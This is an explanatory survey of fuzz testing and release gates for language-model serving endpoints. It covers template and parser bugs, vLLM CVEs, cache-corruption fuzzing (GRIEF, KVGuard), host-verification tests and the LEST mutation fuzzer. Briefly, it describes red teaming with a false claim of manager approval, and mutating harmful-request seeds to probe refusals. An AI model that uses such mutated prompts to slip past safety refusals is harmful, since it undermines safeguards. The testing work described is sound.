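# Fuzz testing language model endpoints before release, and blocking releases on output quality

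## Endpoints, fuzzing and release gates: the background

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is automated testing with large numbers of invalid, unexpected or mutated inputs. Programmers have used it since the late 1980s to find crashes in ordinary software. Some teams that run language models now use it to test an endpoint, the network address and interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its output. Before a release, they send the endpoint malformed requests and altered prompts, log every response in a fixed format, and compute quality metrics from the logs. A rule called a release gate stops the release if any metric misses its threshold. Release gates come from conventional software engineering, where a build that fails its tests does not ship. How well they work for language models is an open question. Little published work examines such a gate as a whole, and most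 of the evidence concerns its parts.

### The path of a request

An endpoint consists of a model and the infrastructure that serves it, and much can go wrong in that infrastructure. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs.

A customer might tell an online shop's support assistant that order 4417 arrived broken and ask for a refund. The shop's program puts the message in a request, along with the shop's instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that looks up an order. The request is in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

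Serving software receives requests, batches them, runs the model and returns its output. It first checks that each request is valid JSON, has the required fields and contains only permitted values. It often also rewrites the request into a standard internal form, which can corrupt it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case an engineer found when running Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, which is open-source serving software. When an earlier message in the conversation had empty text, vLLM turned the empty string into a list holding one empty text item. The code at the next stage could handle only strings, so it pasted the list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks.

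That next stage is the chat template. A language model can only continue a sequence, so the template joins the list of messages into one and inserts control tokens, special markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. It should finish with the markers that open the assistant's turn. Without them, Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Kimi K2 on vLLM had this fault too. For security reasons, vLLM passed a template only the arguments that its code explicitly declared. Kimi's code accepted the argument that requests the opening markers through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without an error. On a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, which should have led to more than 1,200 tool calls, 218 calls succeeded. After the Kimi team repaired both template faults, the figure rose to roughly a thousand. In the newer Kimi K3,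 according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a Python program replaces the text template and builds the prompt's token sequence directly.

Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries and replaces each token with its number. An entry can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes a single byte. Models handle some entries incorrectly. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, describe a model that wrote about an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome" and about a fort-building game when the space was missing. They had two models repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one of these tasks on 17.17% of entries, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86%. These rates overstate how often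 a user would notice a problem, since a model that miscounts the letters of a word may still use the word properly.

Text in a script that the vocabulary barely covers has a different problem. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) describes how the tokenizer of the small model TinyLlama breaks text in Odia, an Indian script, into bytes, which can make a sequence seventeen times longer. The usual diagnostic, the share of unknown tokens, stays at 0.0% because the tokenizer can encode any character as bytes.

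The token numbers then go to the inference engine, the core of the serving software. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the engine as repeating four steps: choose which waiting requests to run, pass them through the model together, add the resulting token to each, and check whether any request has finished. A request finishes when the model produces an end marker, the text reaches a length limit, or a stop phrase chosen by the caller appears. The engine caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them across requests that begin alike. Errors in storing or reusing these results are a separate class of bugs. One of Anthropic's three faults arose during token generation. A misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that almost never belonged, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

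What the model computes at each step is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the caller can usually adjust. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case close to the shop's, with four possible next tokens that stand for four actions and have scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

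| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 2 the assistant denies the request in about one run out of thirteen, and at 0.5 in about one out of a thousand. A tester who sends the prompt once will probably miss the denial at either temperature. Callers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature zero conventionally means "always take the highest-scoring token", which removes the deliberate randomness but not all other variation. In another of Anthropic's bugs, a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens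 sometimes lost the most probable one, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The output parser runs last and sorts the generated text into reasoning, answer and tool calls. Kimi's documentation specifies tool-call labels of the form `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes generated `search:2` instead. vLLM's parser tried to split this label at a full stop, hit an error because there was none, and discarded an otherwise valid tool call.

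Only this parser fault raised an exception. With the others, the server kept running and logged no errors, so classic fuzzing would have missed nearly all of them. The model still produced text, often fluent, from a damaged prompt or a damaged set of probabilities.

### Fuzzing and the oracle problem

Fuzzing began after a researcher logged in to a workstation from home over a telephone line, and rain put stray characters on the line that crashed standard programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the experiment that this researcher and two colleagues then ran. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed the streams to 88 utilities on several versions of the UNIX operating system. On each system, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the available utilities crashed or hung. Fuzz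 could record its output and start its random number generator from a chosen value, so the testers could repeat any failure and look for the cause.

The technique has continued to find bugs. *Fuzz Revisited*, a follow-up from 1995, reported failure rates of 15–43% on commercial versions of UNIX and 9% on Linux, and many of the bugs reported five years earlier were still there. For *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) ran updated versions of the basic tools and broke 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS. Other fuzzers have become less random. Many make small changes to valid samples so that the input passes the program's first checks and reaches the code behind them.

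Fuzz testing depends on an easy way to recognise failure. Testers use the term "oracle" for anything that decides whether an output is a failure. The 1989 study classed each run as a crash, a hang or a success, and counted a run as a success if the program terminated normally, without checking whether its output was correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call this an implicit oracle, because no one needs a specification to know that a crash is wrong.

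Their definitions compare the oracle a tester actually has, D, with an ideal oracle, G, that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The crash oracle is complete for practical purposes, since crashing is hardly ever the right behaviour. It is far from sound, since it accepts any wrong answer from a program that exits normally. A fuzzer that uses it therefore raises few false alarms but misses every failure that is not a crash or a hang. That tradeoff worked very well for finding memory errors in C programs.

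Checking for crashes catches only some of the failures of a shop's language model endpoint. If the endpoint politely tells a customer to return an item within 14 days, whether that reply is a failure depends on the shop's policy, what the customer said earlier, and whether an unhelpful but accurate reply counts as a failure. Most language model output has no reference that defines what is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, attributes the problem to open-ended output, multiple valid responses to one input, sensitivity to context, and non-determinism, and adds that human labellers may also disagree about what is correct.

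Barr and colleagues observe that when no automated oracle is available, a person has to judge the output. In a fuzzing run of 100,000 replies, people can check only small samples. Teams write exact checks where they can, such as whether a reply is valid JSON or calls only tools that exist, and often have another language model judge the rest. Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed research on such oracles in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* and found that in just over half of the studies, the oracles reach a verdict without a specification. They argue that the first question to ask about such an oracle is what evidence one would use to defend its verdict.

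### From unit test to release gate

Release gates were originally built around a much easier kind of test, the unit test, which runs one small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with a value the programmer wrote down. For example, a function that adds 20% tax to 100 must return 120. The outcome is the same on every run unless something has changed, and when the test fails, a recent edit is usually the cause. In continuous integration, programmers merge every change into the shared code quickly, and a server builds the program and runs all its tests each time.

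A gate is a rule in the release process that passes, holds or rejects a build based on measured values. The simplest gate requires every unit test to pass. A gate for the shop's assistant might instead require 99.5% of replies to mutated requests to be valid JSON. That 99.5% is a threshold somebody has to choose, which wasn't necessary for the tax function.

Many teams add a canary release, in which a small share of real traffic goes to the new version first and the rest follows only if nothing looks wrong. Unlike a gate before release, a canary release tests on real requests, but any failures affect real users. Both measures can miss bugs. All three of Anthropic's 2025 bugs got past its usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. One of its remedies was a test for unexpected characters in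 the output, which is about as close to a crash oracle as a check on text can get.

### One prompt, four kinds of test

People often use "fuzzing", "benchmarking", "red teaming" and "load testing" loosely. Testers can use the refund message about order 4417 in all four, but they do something different with it in each.

In a benchmark, the message is one item in a set of perhaps a thousand, each with a reference answer ("refund due: yes"). The result is the share of items the model gets right. The set stays the same from run to run because its purpose is to compare models or versions.

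A fuzzer uses the message as a seed prompt, a starting point for variants. It cuts the JSON off halfway, gives the order number ten thousand digits, drops letters, repeats the complaint five hundred times, or translates it into Odia. Nobody has written correct answers for these variants, so the checks have to be general: whether the endpoint replied, whether the reply parses, and whether it refers to the order the customer named.

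Red teaming starts from a goal, such as getting a refund the shop does not owe. A person, or a model playing the attacker, claims that the manager has already approved the payment, reads the reply, and tries another story. One success is a finding, however many attempts it took. Failed attempts are weak evidence that the endpoint is safe, because the next attacker may be cleverer.

A load test sends the same message many times, for example five hundred times a second. It measures the time until the first token arrives, the number of tokens per second and the number of errors, but not the content of the replies. vLLM includes a load-testing tool that sends requests at random intervals to imitate real traffic. Gordic, like many engineers, calls such speed tests "benchmarks", so a service that "passed its benchmarks" may not have been tested for the quality of its answers.

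The categories overlap in practice. A fuzzer that mutates known attack prompts automates part of a red team's work, and one that sends malformed requests at high speed also load-tests the endpoint.

### Who runs the gate

*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the system under test as a combination of a component (often a prompt), a model and a configuration. Changing any of these creates a new system that may behave differently on the same input. Both model developers and application builders run release gates on such systems. A developer can change everything, including the model itself by retraining it, while someone building an application on another party's model can change only the prompts, code and supplier. Much of the available tooling is for builders. Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, the open-source test frameworks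 compared in the paper, all target applications rather than the underlying models.

A failed gate therefore leads to different work than a failed classical test. Terragni notes that a failing classical test points to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model failure may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the tester never saw. The developer can fine-tune the model, and the shop can reword its instructions, filter replies, require a person to approve refunds, or switch to another model.

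Kimi K2 shows how much the supplier can matter. After the template repairs, more than 300 tool calls on vLLM still failed validation, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model can generate, but vLLM had no such component at the time. Moonshot's customers would have avoided these failures, but a company using K2 through vLLM would have had to catch them in its own code.

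Builders also face changes they did not make. One of Anthropic's bugs sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Starting on August 5, 2025, it affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. That change would not have triggered a release gate that runs only when an application's own code changes.

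## Malformed and badly timed requests to the serving software

The serving software is the part of an endpoint most like the UNIX utilities that the first fuzzer crashed, because it is ordinary code that reads input from strangers. A malformed request is one that breaks the interface's rules. For example, its JSON may stop halfway, it may lack a required field, or a field may hold text where the rules require a number. The wording of the prompt doesn't affect whether a request is malformed. If a customer pastes half of a broken JSON file into the shop's chat box, the request is still valid because the shop's program sends the pasted text as a string inside well-formed JSON.

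Malformed requests are harder to tell from valid ones when a field has its own grammar. Many endpoints let the caller attach a JSON schema, which describes the fields and types the reply must have, or a regular expression, a pattern the reply must match. A request can be valid JSON but contain a pattern that no compiler accepts. That request is malformed too, but a checker that looks only at the outer JSON will let it through. Rules also differ between models. Most endpoints accept a temperature of 0.7, but Moonshot fixes the temperature of its K2 Thinking model at 1.0, so a host of that model should refuse the request. A tester therefore has to state which rules apply.

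Malformed requests largely avoid the oracle problem because the interface determines the correct response. The server should refuse the request, give a reason, and keep serving everyone else. The status code alone doesn't show whether it did. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, recorded how commercial hosts of open-weight models reported errors in late 2025. Some returned 200, the code for success, with an error message or nothing in the body. Others returned 400, the code for a caller's mistake, when their own service had failed. A fuzzer that reads only the code would score the 200 as an accepted request and the 400 as a correct refusal. A better test also reads the body, then sends a harmless request to see whether the server still answers.

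### Four flaws in vLLM

Four flaws that security databases published in 2025 involve vLLM mishandling malformed input. Each has a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known security flaws.

Two of these flaws concern structured output, where the server uses the caller's schema or pattern to restrict which tokens the model may generate. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025) reports that an invalid JSON schema crashed the server. *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, reports that an invalid regular expression did the same. OSV classes the regular expression flaw as an uncaught exception, meaning that the server had no code to catch the error and reject the request.

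The third flaw was in the handling of tool definitions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48944* (2025) explains that vLLM did not validate their pattern and data type fields before compiling or parsing them. A single request with an unexpected value crashed the inference worker, the process that runs the model, and the worker stayed down until someone restarted it. All three flaws affected versions from 0.8.0 until version 0.9.0 fixed them. The advisories for the regular expression and tool definition flaws point to the same code change.

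The last flaw involved extra arguments that a caller can pass to the chat template. OSV's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes how vLLM used these arguments before validating them properly. Certain arguments could tie up the API server for long periods, delaying all other requests. Version 0.11.1 fixed this. The case is borderline under the definition, because the request has the right outer form and only the template determines which arguments make sense.

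A crude fuzzer could have found the crashes, because each takes one bad request, with no particular timing, and kills the process. The last three flaws are rated as having a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, so they stop the service but do not make it give wrong answers.

### Valid requests at the wrong moment

Strict input validation would probably not remove most of the danger, because studies of past bugs suggest that malformed input is not the main source. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five engines, traced their bugs to 28 root causes, and concluded that testers need to check for more than crashes. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine. Silent errors lower the quality of the output without raising any error. Among the 70 that developers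 had closed, the most common symptom (43.8%) was plausible text with lower benchmark scores. In one case, developers spent months misdiagnosing a fault in which vLLM misapplied the attention window of Google's Gemma 3, which reduced the model's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30%.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that sends only valid requests and varies when they arrive and how they overlap.

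The timing of requests matters because they share memory. The engine stores intermediate results in the KV cache (named for the "key" and "value" vectors it holds), which consists of fixed-size blocks of GPU memory. Some blocks serve several requests at once, and when a request ends, the engine gives the blocks that only it was using to another request. If the engine tracks the blocks incorrectly, a request can read a block that now belongs to another request. This doesn't cause a crash, because the address is still valid inside the cache.

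GRIEF's input is a timed sequence of client events. Zhao and colleagues call it a trace, though engineers more often use that word for the structured record of everything a system did to answer one request. A trace for the shop might send the message about order 4417, send another customer's message four milliseconds later, and cancel the first before its reply is complete. Each request has an identifier, which lets a later event cancel it, and belongs to a prompt family. Requests in the same family always contain the same text, so wording cannot be the reason an answer changes between runs.

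GRIEF mutates traces in three ways:

- **Timing:** it keeps the events but shifts them, so that requests join the same batch or just miss it.
- **Events:** it adds, deletes or changes a send, a wait, a cancellation or a disconnection.
- **Splicing:** it joins pieces of different traces. A directed version lines up a stretch that fills the cache with a stretch of heavy traffic from another trace.

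The fuzzer watches latency, memory use and cache events, keeps the traces that put the server under strain, and mutates those further.

GRIEF's oracle has three stages. After every run, it first checks for timeouts, stalls, very late first tokens, corrupted output and cache memory that the engine never released, and treats any hit as a candidate failure. GRIEF then replays the trace without random sampling and compares the outputs. If the engine publishes its cache events, the last stage checks them for impossible histories, such as a block that the engine filled under one adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises a shared model) and reused under another. GRIEF files such a finding only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs, or four out of five.

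### Near-ties and real corruption

The replay stage needs a rule for the small differences that remain when random sampling is off. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the mix of requests in a batch. This can swap the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores.

Let y be the original output, y′ the replayed one, and p the first position where they differ. Let L_p(t) be the log-probability that the replay gave to token t at that position. GRIEF computes how strongly the replay preferred its own token:

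Δ = L_p(y′_p) − L_p(y_p)

GRIEF drops the case as a near-tie if the original token is among the replay's N most likely tokens and Δ is below a tolerance ε. Otherwise it reports a true positive.

Suppose N is 5 and ε is 0.5, so the replay's token may be up to 1.65 times as likely as the original. The table shows three invented replies to a customer whose lamp arrived broken.

| Original token | Replay token | Replay's probabilities for the two | Δ | Verdict |
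|---|---|---|---|---|
| "within" (14 days) | "in" | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.09 | Near-tie |
| "kettle" | "lamp" | 0.0002 and 0.97 | 8.49 | Corruption |
| "deny" | "approve" | 0.38 and 0.42 | 0.10 | Near-tie |

The first two verdicts are sensible. A model given the lamp message intact would hardly ever write "kettle", so it probably received something else. The third verdict shows a limitation of the rule, which measures how close the two tokens were but not how much the change matters. If a cache fault nudged the model from "approve" to "deny", GRIEF would drop the case. The rule also checks only the first difference, so a harmless change of wording early in a reply can hide corruption later. Zhao and colleagues made the rule conservative because they wanted findings that developers could reproduce.

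Ekka, which diagnoses silent errors after someone has noticed them, separates rounding from defects inside the model instead. It runs the suspect engine and a trusted reference implementation on the same prompt, then compares the output of each component:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the suspect engine's result and X_R is the reference's, both at low numerical precision. Y_R is the reference's result at full precision, and ε only prevents division by zero. If rounding alone changes the reference's result by 0.010 and the suspect engine's result differs from the reference's by 0.012, R is 1.2 and rounding could plausibly explain the difference. If the suspect engine's result differs by 0.4, R is 40. Ekka looks for the earliest component where R rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real silent errors, it identified the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases, at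 about $30 per error. It also found four new errors that developers confirmed. It needs access to the engine's internals, so it suits engine developers and hosts.

### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They used a model with half a billion parameters to keep runs quick and avoid overloading the hardware. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE numbers. Their summary table adds up to 13, and the paper does not explain the difference.

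| Class of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or loss of progress | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A fuzzer that detected only server crashes would have caught at most two of these. The results show that considerable risk remains even after input is validated. They do not establish that valid requests are more dangerous than malformed ones, because GRIEF sent no malformed requests and nobody ran a conventional fuzzer on the same versions for the same time.

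GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The trace has 53 events and mixes requests for different adapters while the cache is nearly full. SGLang accepts each request on its own, but together they left the scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matching the adapters in memory, and an internal check then ended the process. The server kept answering other requests for a while before it crashed, so its logs contained little evidence of the cause. Replaying the saved trace crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

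In the slowdown case, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM and normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. Another client then repeatedly sent one type of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, compared with 3,618 in the earlier baseline phase, and their median wait was 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase, which doesn't match any of the ratios between their published percentiles (about 1,150 to 1,550). Any such ratio understates the harm, because most requests got no token at all. The server reported no errors, and the delay disappeared when the interfering client stopped.

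The corruption finding is the most serious and the least certain. Zhao and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model school maths problems under three conditions, with ten trials each: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the suspected cache bug. The model's answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, it wrote fluent solutions with wrong results, such as 63 where the correct answer was 87. The paper describes this as contamination of one request's output by another. It did not find text leaking between customers. When the testers replaced the triggering prompt with a long string of digits, the wrong answer stayed bit-for-bit identical.

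The paper links this bug to CVE-2026-7141. GCVE's entry, *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), is dated April 27, and its August 25 update marks the flaw as disputed. According to OSV's copy, *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the issue, and a third party suggested that ordinary rounding could explain the divergence, because vLLM batches concurrent requests differently depending on when they arrive.

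Some of the paper's evidence is consistent with rounding differences caused by batching. If the triggering request changes the batch in the same way every time, rounding would also produce the same wrong answer whatever the request contains. In the 87-to-63 example, the correct and corrupted solutions first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". The model could easily have given these wordings nearly equal probability, and the arithmetic goes wrong only later. However, a normal concurrent request changed nothing in ten trials, though it may have produced a different batch. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of batching. If the wrong answers persist with it switched on, batching and rounding cannot be the cause. Neither record mentions a run with this setting on.

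### Checking the cache itself

The dispute arose because GRIEF mostly infers cache faults from their effects. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks the cache directly. For each block, it keeps a small record of which requests may read or write the block and which entries hold data. It compares every allocation, table lookup and memory access with that record and reports a violation at the step that caused it, even if the output text doesn't change.

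When Cheong and colleagues replayed 29 past cache bugs from vLLM and SGLang, KVGuard reported every bug on the faulty version and nothing on the repaired one. It also found eight new bugs, with no false positives. One of the past bugs made 30 of 64 outputs differ from those of the repaired version, but most of the past bugs produced no visible symptom in the replay, and GRIEF's checks would tend to miss these. Of the 37 old and new bugs, 23 show up only in the GPU's copy of the block table or in the memory accesses, which GRIEF's cache events do not cover.

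KVGuard can check only what the engine does during a test, so it needs another tool to generate awkward traffic. Cheong and colleagues suggest pairing it with a fuzzer such as GRIEF, which is good at finding such traffic and could use KVGuard's exact checks as its oracle. They intend KVGuard for continuous integration and pre-release testing, where the slowdown is tolerable. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it slowed generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, but in the worst runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts, it slowed generation more than threefold. It cannot detect faults outside the cache, such as the misconfiguration that put Thai characters into Claude's answers in 2025.

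### The same model on different hosts

A company that rents a model from a host cannot attach KVGuard to the host's servers, so it can only send requests and compare the replies with those of a trusted endpoint. Moonshot AI began publishing tools for this comparison after it saw that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*). In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the Kimi team traces many complaints about odd benchmark scores to hosts and users running the model with the wrong sampling settings.

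The current tool, Kimi Vendor Verifier, therefore starts by testing how the host handles requests. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the tool sends forbidden values of the fixed settings, which the host must refuse, and the default values, which it must accept. A host fails if it returns a success code for a forbidden value. If it accepts the wrong temperature without an error, for example, it will return fluent text from a badly configured model.

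Only hosts that pass go on to the benchmarks, which cover reading text in images, other visual questions, tool calls, coding, and a mathematics competition. The long answers in the mathematics competition expose cache bugs and the effects of quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory). The whole sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can run the checks before customers arrive.

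Other researchers compare hosts statistically. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested seven routes to a DeepSeek model, the official one and six third-party hosts. They sent each of 12 short prompts 50 times to every route, counted the answers, and measured how far the shares q_i departed from the official probabilities p_i:

D = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

If the official model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with 0.3, and a host's answers split evenly, D is about 0.09. Even a faithful host's answers will deviate from these probabilities by chance, so Wu and colleagues subtracted the average D that chance would produce. The official route then scored −0.0007. The six others scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all the differences were statistically significant.

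That result shows the hosts behaved differently on those prompts at that time. The cause could be quantization, different software or a different model. The result does not show that customers got worse answers, and the scores had little detectable association with accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. A host that recognises the test prompts could also send them to a faithful copy of the model and everything else to a cheaper one.

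*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied another statistical test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. At one of them, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The test found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics questions at any of three providers. It used a 5% significance level, at which a faithful service would fail about one test in twenty.

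### Which faults can block a release outright

A strict blocking test, in which one failure stops the release, needs results that require no interpretation and failures that can be reproduced. The 2025 vLLM crashes meet both conditions. A team can keep a set of malformed values for every field of its interface and require the server to reject each one without crashing. Kimi's settings check works the same way.

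The SGLang crash can also be used as a release-blocking test once someone has saved the trace. New fuzzing runs are too inconsistent for this, because they can find nothing in a build one day and crash the same build the next. It makes more sense to fuzz continuously, add the trace of each confirmed failure to a saved set, and block a release only when replaying one of those traces causes a failure.

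A KVGuard violation is just as exact, although it may have no visible effect. Cheong and colleagues argue for fixing these violations anyway, because a later change to the GPU code could turn a harmless stray read into corrupted output. That is a good reason to block a release over them, but a clean run covers only the paths its traffic exercised.

A test for slowdowns always needs a threshold, because a 20% slowdown could be noise. A jump from 12 milliseconds to 18 seconds will exceed any reasonable threshold.

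Changed text is a poor reason to block a release automatically unless the engine runs in a mode that removes the effects of batching. In that mode, with random sampling off, the same build should repeat its output exactly, and any difference points to a fault. In normal operation, a changed answer is a possible failure for someone to examine. Differences between hosts are an even weaker reason to block. A team that required no detectable difference from the official endpoint would have rejected all six third-party hosts that Wu and colleagues tested.

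## Mutated prompts: how they are generated and what they have found

A request can follow every rule of the interface and still contain very strange text. Customers mistype, paste in half a log file, or repeat one complaint for ten pages. The server should accept all of this, so the outcome depends on the model. A mutated prompt is a valid request whose text a fuzzer has changed. The table sorts unusual text into seven kinds, with examples from the shop.

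| Kind | Harmless example | A sensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "My lmap arived brokne" | Treats the message as correctly spelled |
| Odd Unicode | "lamp" with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "a" | Reads it as "lamp" |
| Broken or truncated JSON | `{"order": 4417, "item": "la` pasted into the chat | Uses the order number and asks what is wrong |
| Under-trained tokens (vocabulary entries that rarely occurred in training) | "Does your site use fortawesome icons?" | Recognises the icon library |
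| Extreme length | The same complaint five hundred times, with the order number once in the middle | Finds the order number |
| Paraphrase | "The lamp was in pieces when I opened the box" | Same as for "My lamp arrived broken" |
| Conflicting instructions | "Answer in one word and explain your reasons fully" | Points out the conflict or finds a compromise |

A prompt longer than the model's input limit counts as a malformed request instead.

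Researchers have studied some of these kinds much more than others. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered benchmark prompts by changing words, padding, adding context and paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models when words changed or context was added, but padding affected it little. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant context and constraints until the average prompt was about seventeen times longer, and models hallucinated more. None of the fuzzers described below is designed to produce odd Unicode, broken JSON or under-trained tokens. The vocabulary tests in *GlitchPatch* remain the most direct evidence on under-trained tokens.

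### The mutation loop

Most prompt fuzzers run some version of the same loop. A clear example is LEST, which Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, built to test whether models behave as their developers' safety documents claim. The seeds are 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. LEST works as follows:

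1. Put the 97 seed prompts in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool at random.
3. Pick at random one of the mutation operators that fit this prompt, and apply it.
4. Run four automatic checks on the result, and discard it if it fails one that applies.
5. Otherwise add it to the pool, where a later round may mutate it again.
6. Go back to step 2 until 20 minutes have passed.

Moshood and colleagues ran the loop five times from the same seeds. Because of step 5, a variant can be the product of several operators in a row. LEST has seven operators, shown here on harmless text:

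| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Where can I return a broken lamp? | Where can I return a damaged lamp? |
| Modifier insertion | Where can I return a broken lamp? | Where can I quickly return a broken lamp? |
| Deletion of an adjective or adverb | Where can I return a broken lamp? | Where can I return a lamp? |
| First to third person | Where can I return a broken lamp? | Where can a person return a broken lamp? |
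| Third to first person | Where can someone return a lamp? | Where can I return a lamp? |
| Paraphrase by a small language model | Where can I return a broken lamp? | Which place takes back lamps that broke? |
| Identity swap | Suggest a gift for a Polish colleague | Suggest a gift for a Kenyan colleague |

The four checks have fixed cut-offs:

- A classifier trained to recognise acceptable English must give the variant a score of at least 0.5.
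- Its perplexity must not exceed twice that of the seed. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and LEST uses the old model GPT-2 for this.
- Its meaning must stay close to the original. A small model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors must be at least 0.80. LEST skips this check for identity swaps, which change the vector by design.
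- It must not be a near-copy. Its character-level similarity to the seed, and to the prompt it came from, must not exceed 0.95.

The last check uses the ratio 2M / T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. One wrong letter in a 60-character prompt gives 2 × 59 / 120 = 0.983, so LEST discards the mutated prompt. The grammar and perplexity checks will remove much of the other odd text in the first table. LEST therefore tests changes in ordinary wording. A team that wants to test typing errors needs a fuzzer with looser checks.

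The five runs produced far too many variants to send to commercial models, so Moshood and colleagues selected a smaller set. They considered the most heavily mutated prompts first, raised the meaning cut-off to 0.85, and required a minimum distance between the words of each variant and those of its seed:

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of words in the two texts. "Where can I return a broken lamp" and "Where can I return a damaged lamp" share six of eight distinct words, so J is 0.25. Variants of the same seed also had to differ from each other by the minimum distance. A minimum of 0.20 would have kept 11,081 prompts from all 97 seeds, and a minimum of 0.60 would have kept 205 prompts from 48 seeds. The chosen minimum of 0.40 kept 1,849 prompts from 87 seeds. Removing 13 that a classifier no longer labeled harmful left 1,836.

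### Fuzzers that use the replies

LEST generates prompts without using the models' replies, so every model gets the same 1,836 variants, and a team could save such a set and run it on each new build. The drawback is that most of LEST's tests use prompts that the model handles well. A guided fuzzer instead scores each reply and makes new prompts from the earlier prompts that came closest to causing a failure.

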